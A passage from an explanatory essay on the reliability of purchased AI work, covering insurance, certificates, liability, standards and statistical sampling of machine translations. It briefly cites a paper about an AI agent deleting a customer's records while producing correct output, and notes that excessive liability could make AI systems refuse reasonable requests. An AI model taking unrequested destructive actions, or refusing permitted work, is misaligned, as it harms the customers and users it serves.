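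In 2025 a startup called Armilla launched policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when the policy began to 85%, the buyer might be able to claim, but not for errors the chatbot made while it was still at 95%. The policy therefore protects buyers against a decline in quality, but not against accepting too many errors in the first place. Somebody also has to measure the tool's accuracy before the insurer can judge whether it has declined, and many buyers never do that themselves.

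### Certificates and minimum standards

A certificate can help a reliable supplier stand out, but only if buyers understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of two competing AI suppliers. Each can offer a cheap, fast AI model or a more reliable one that costs more to develop and run. The reliable supplier can pay for an honest certificate, but only some users know what it means. The rest choose by price and speed.

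As a made-up example, suppose the reliable model saves the average user $10 in errors and costs $3 more to run. If one user in five understands the certificate, users will pay on average only $2 extra for the reliable model. That doesn't cover the extra $3, so neither supplier offers it, even though it would leave the average user $7 better off before development costs. Zhang, Li and Bao call this a quality trap.

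| Remedy | What changes in the example | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer certificates | If 40% of users understand them, users will pay $4 extra, which covers the $3 | Users have different needs and enough of them can understand the certificate |
| Liability | If the supplier has to pay $2 of the $10 loss, the reliable model in effect costs only $1 more | Errors do a lot of harm, users can't spot them and victims can trace them |
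| Minimum standard | Both suppliers must offer the reliable model | Errors are costly for almost everyone |

A minimum standard can also make users worse off. If people use the model for party invitations and errors cost them only $1 on average, the standard makes them pay $3 more to avoid a $1 loss. Zhang, Li and Bao therefore favour standards for particular uses, such as medicine or legal compliance, over a single standard for all AI. They also suggest combining remedies, such as reducing liability for suppliers that pass an independent audit. They warn that too much liability could discourage useful products or make AI systems refuse reasonable requests.

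The model shows how a market could fail, but it includes no data on how often AI markets do. It also uses average demand, so it leaves out the case of a supplier that charges a high price and sells only to the fifth of users who understand the certificate. Specialist tools for law firms are already sold somewhat like this.

Earlier cases suggest that competent screening can help keep reliability up. CloudResearch's screening of MTurk workers more than doubled the share of usable survey responses at little extra cost. American licensing rules set a minimum standard for radiologists who read scans from abroad, and the offshore service made few serious errors. The Section 1557 rule for hospital translations, by contrast, requires reviewers to be qualified but doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

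### Checking a sample

A buyer can check a random sample to find out how reliable its work is, without waiting for a new law. Suppose the cooker firm has 100,000 pages of machine translation. Reviewing every page at $8 would cost $800,000. The firm can instead choose 299 pages at random and pay a careful reviewer about $2,400 to check them.

If 1% of all pages contained an error, each page chosen would have a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 299 were right would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if the reviewer finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The sample would be the same size for a million pages. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 pages and cost about $24,000.

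A good batch can fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the reviewer has a 78% chance of finding at least one error in 299 pages. A firm that wants to allow one error and keep the same confidence needs to check 473 pages, which costs about $3,800.

The reviewer also has to catch the errors in the sample. If she catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 299 pages shows only that the error rate is below 1.25%, and the firm needs 373 clean pages to bring that limit back to 1%. The firm can use planted errors to estimate her catch rate and judge how far to trust a clean result.

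Sampling measures the error rate but corrects only the few errors it finds. An error rate just under 1% could still leave nearly 1,000 bad pages in the batch, so the firm has to decide whether that is acceptable for the text.

### What a sample can miss

A sample is likely to miss a rare but dangerous error. If one page in 10,000 contains an error that could kill someone, a sample of 299 pages has only a 3% chance of including such a page. The firm should therefore check every page where an error could kill someone, such as those about the pressure valve, and sample the rest.

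A clean sample is also weak evidence about next month's work if the supplier has changed the model, so the firm needs a new sample after each update. The firm could also check 25 pages a week for $200, because suppliers don't always announce changes and performance can drift even without one. After 12 weeks without an error, it would have a clean sample of 300 pages, though a sudden drop in quality might take several weeks to show up.

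Some faults don't show in the finished work, however many pages a reviewer reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that checking an AI agent's finished output doesn't reliably reveal its errors. An agent might produce a correct report but delete a customer's records along the way, and a reviewer would need a log of the agent's actions to discover the deletion. Likewise, a reviewer who reads only the Polish translation can't tell that the machine left out a warning.

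Using AI to choose what to check can also cause buyers to miss errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. When the AI was worse at finding errors than the researchers' main assumption, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if staff checked only the cases it flagged, and 25 did if staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. If staff checked only flagged cases, even an AI that found every error it was able to detect raised the number only to 21, because it could not detect some kinds of error. These results are simulated, but they suggest that a buyer that lets AI pick the suspicious pages should also check some of the others at random.

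### How much checking is enough?

Once the firm knows its error rate, it can use the earlier rule for the $8 reviewer to match the amount of checking to the harm an error would do. If each reader catches 80% of the remaining errors, the next reader has only a fifth as many to find, so an error must be five times as harmful to justify that reader's fee.

| Check on every page | Worth paying for if 5% of pages start with an error | Worth paying for if 1% do |
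|---|---|---|
| One reader | Above $200 | Above $1,000 |
| A second, independent reader | Above $1,000 | Above $5,000 |
| A third, independent reader | Above $5,000 | Above $25,000 |

With an error rate of 1%, the firm can rely on samples for the page about lid colours. If a mistake in the cleaning instructions would ruin $1,500 worth of cookers, one reader is worth paying for on that page. A wrong pressure setting could do far more than $25,000 of harm, so three readers would be worth their fees if they really were independent. An engineer who tests the printed setting on a real cooker may be better than a third reader, because she is less likely to repeat the other two's mistakes.

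The firm has to count its customers' losses as well as its own. Otherwise, it will only spot-check some pages that one or two people should read.
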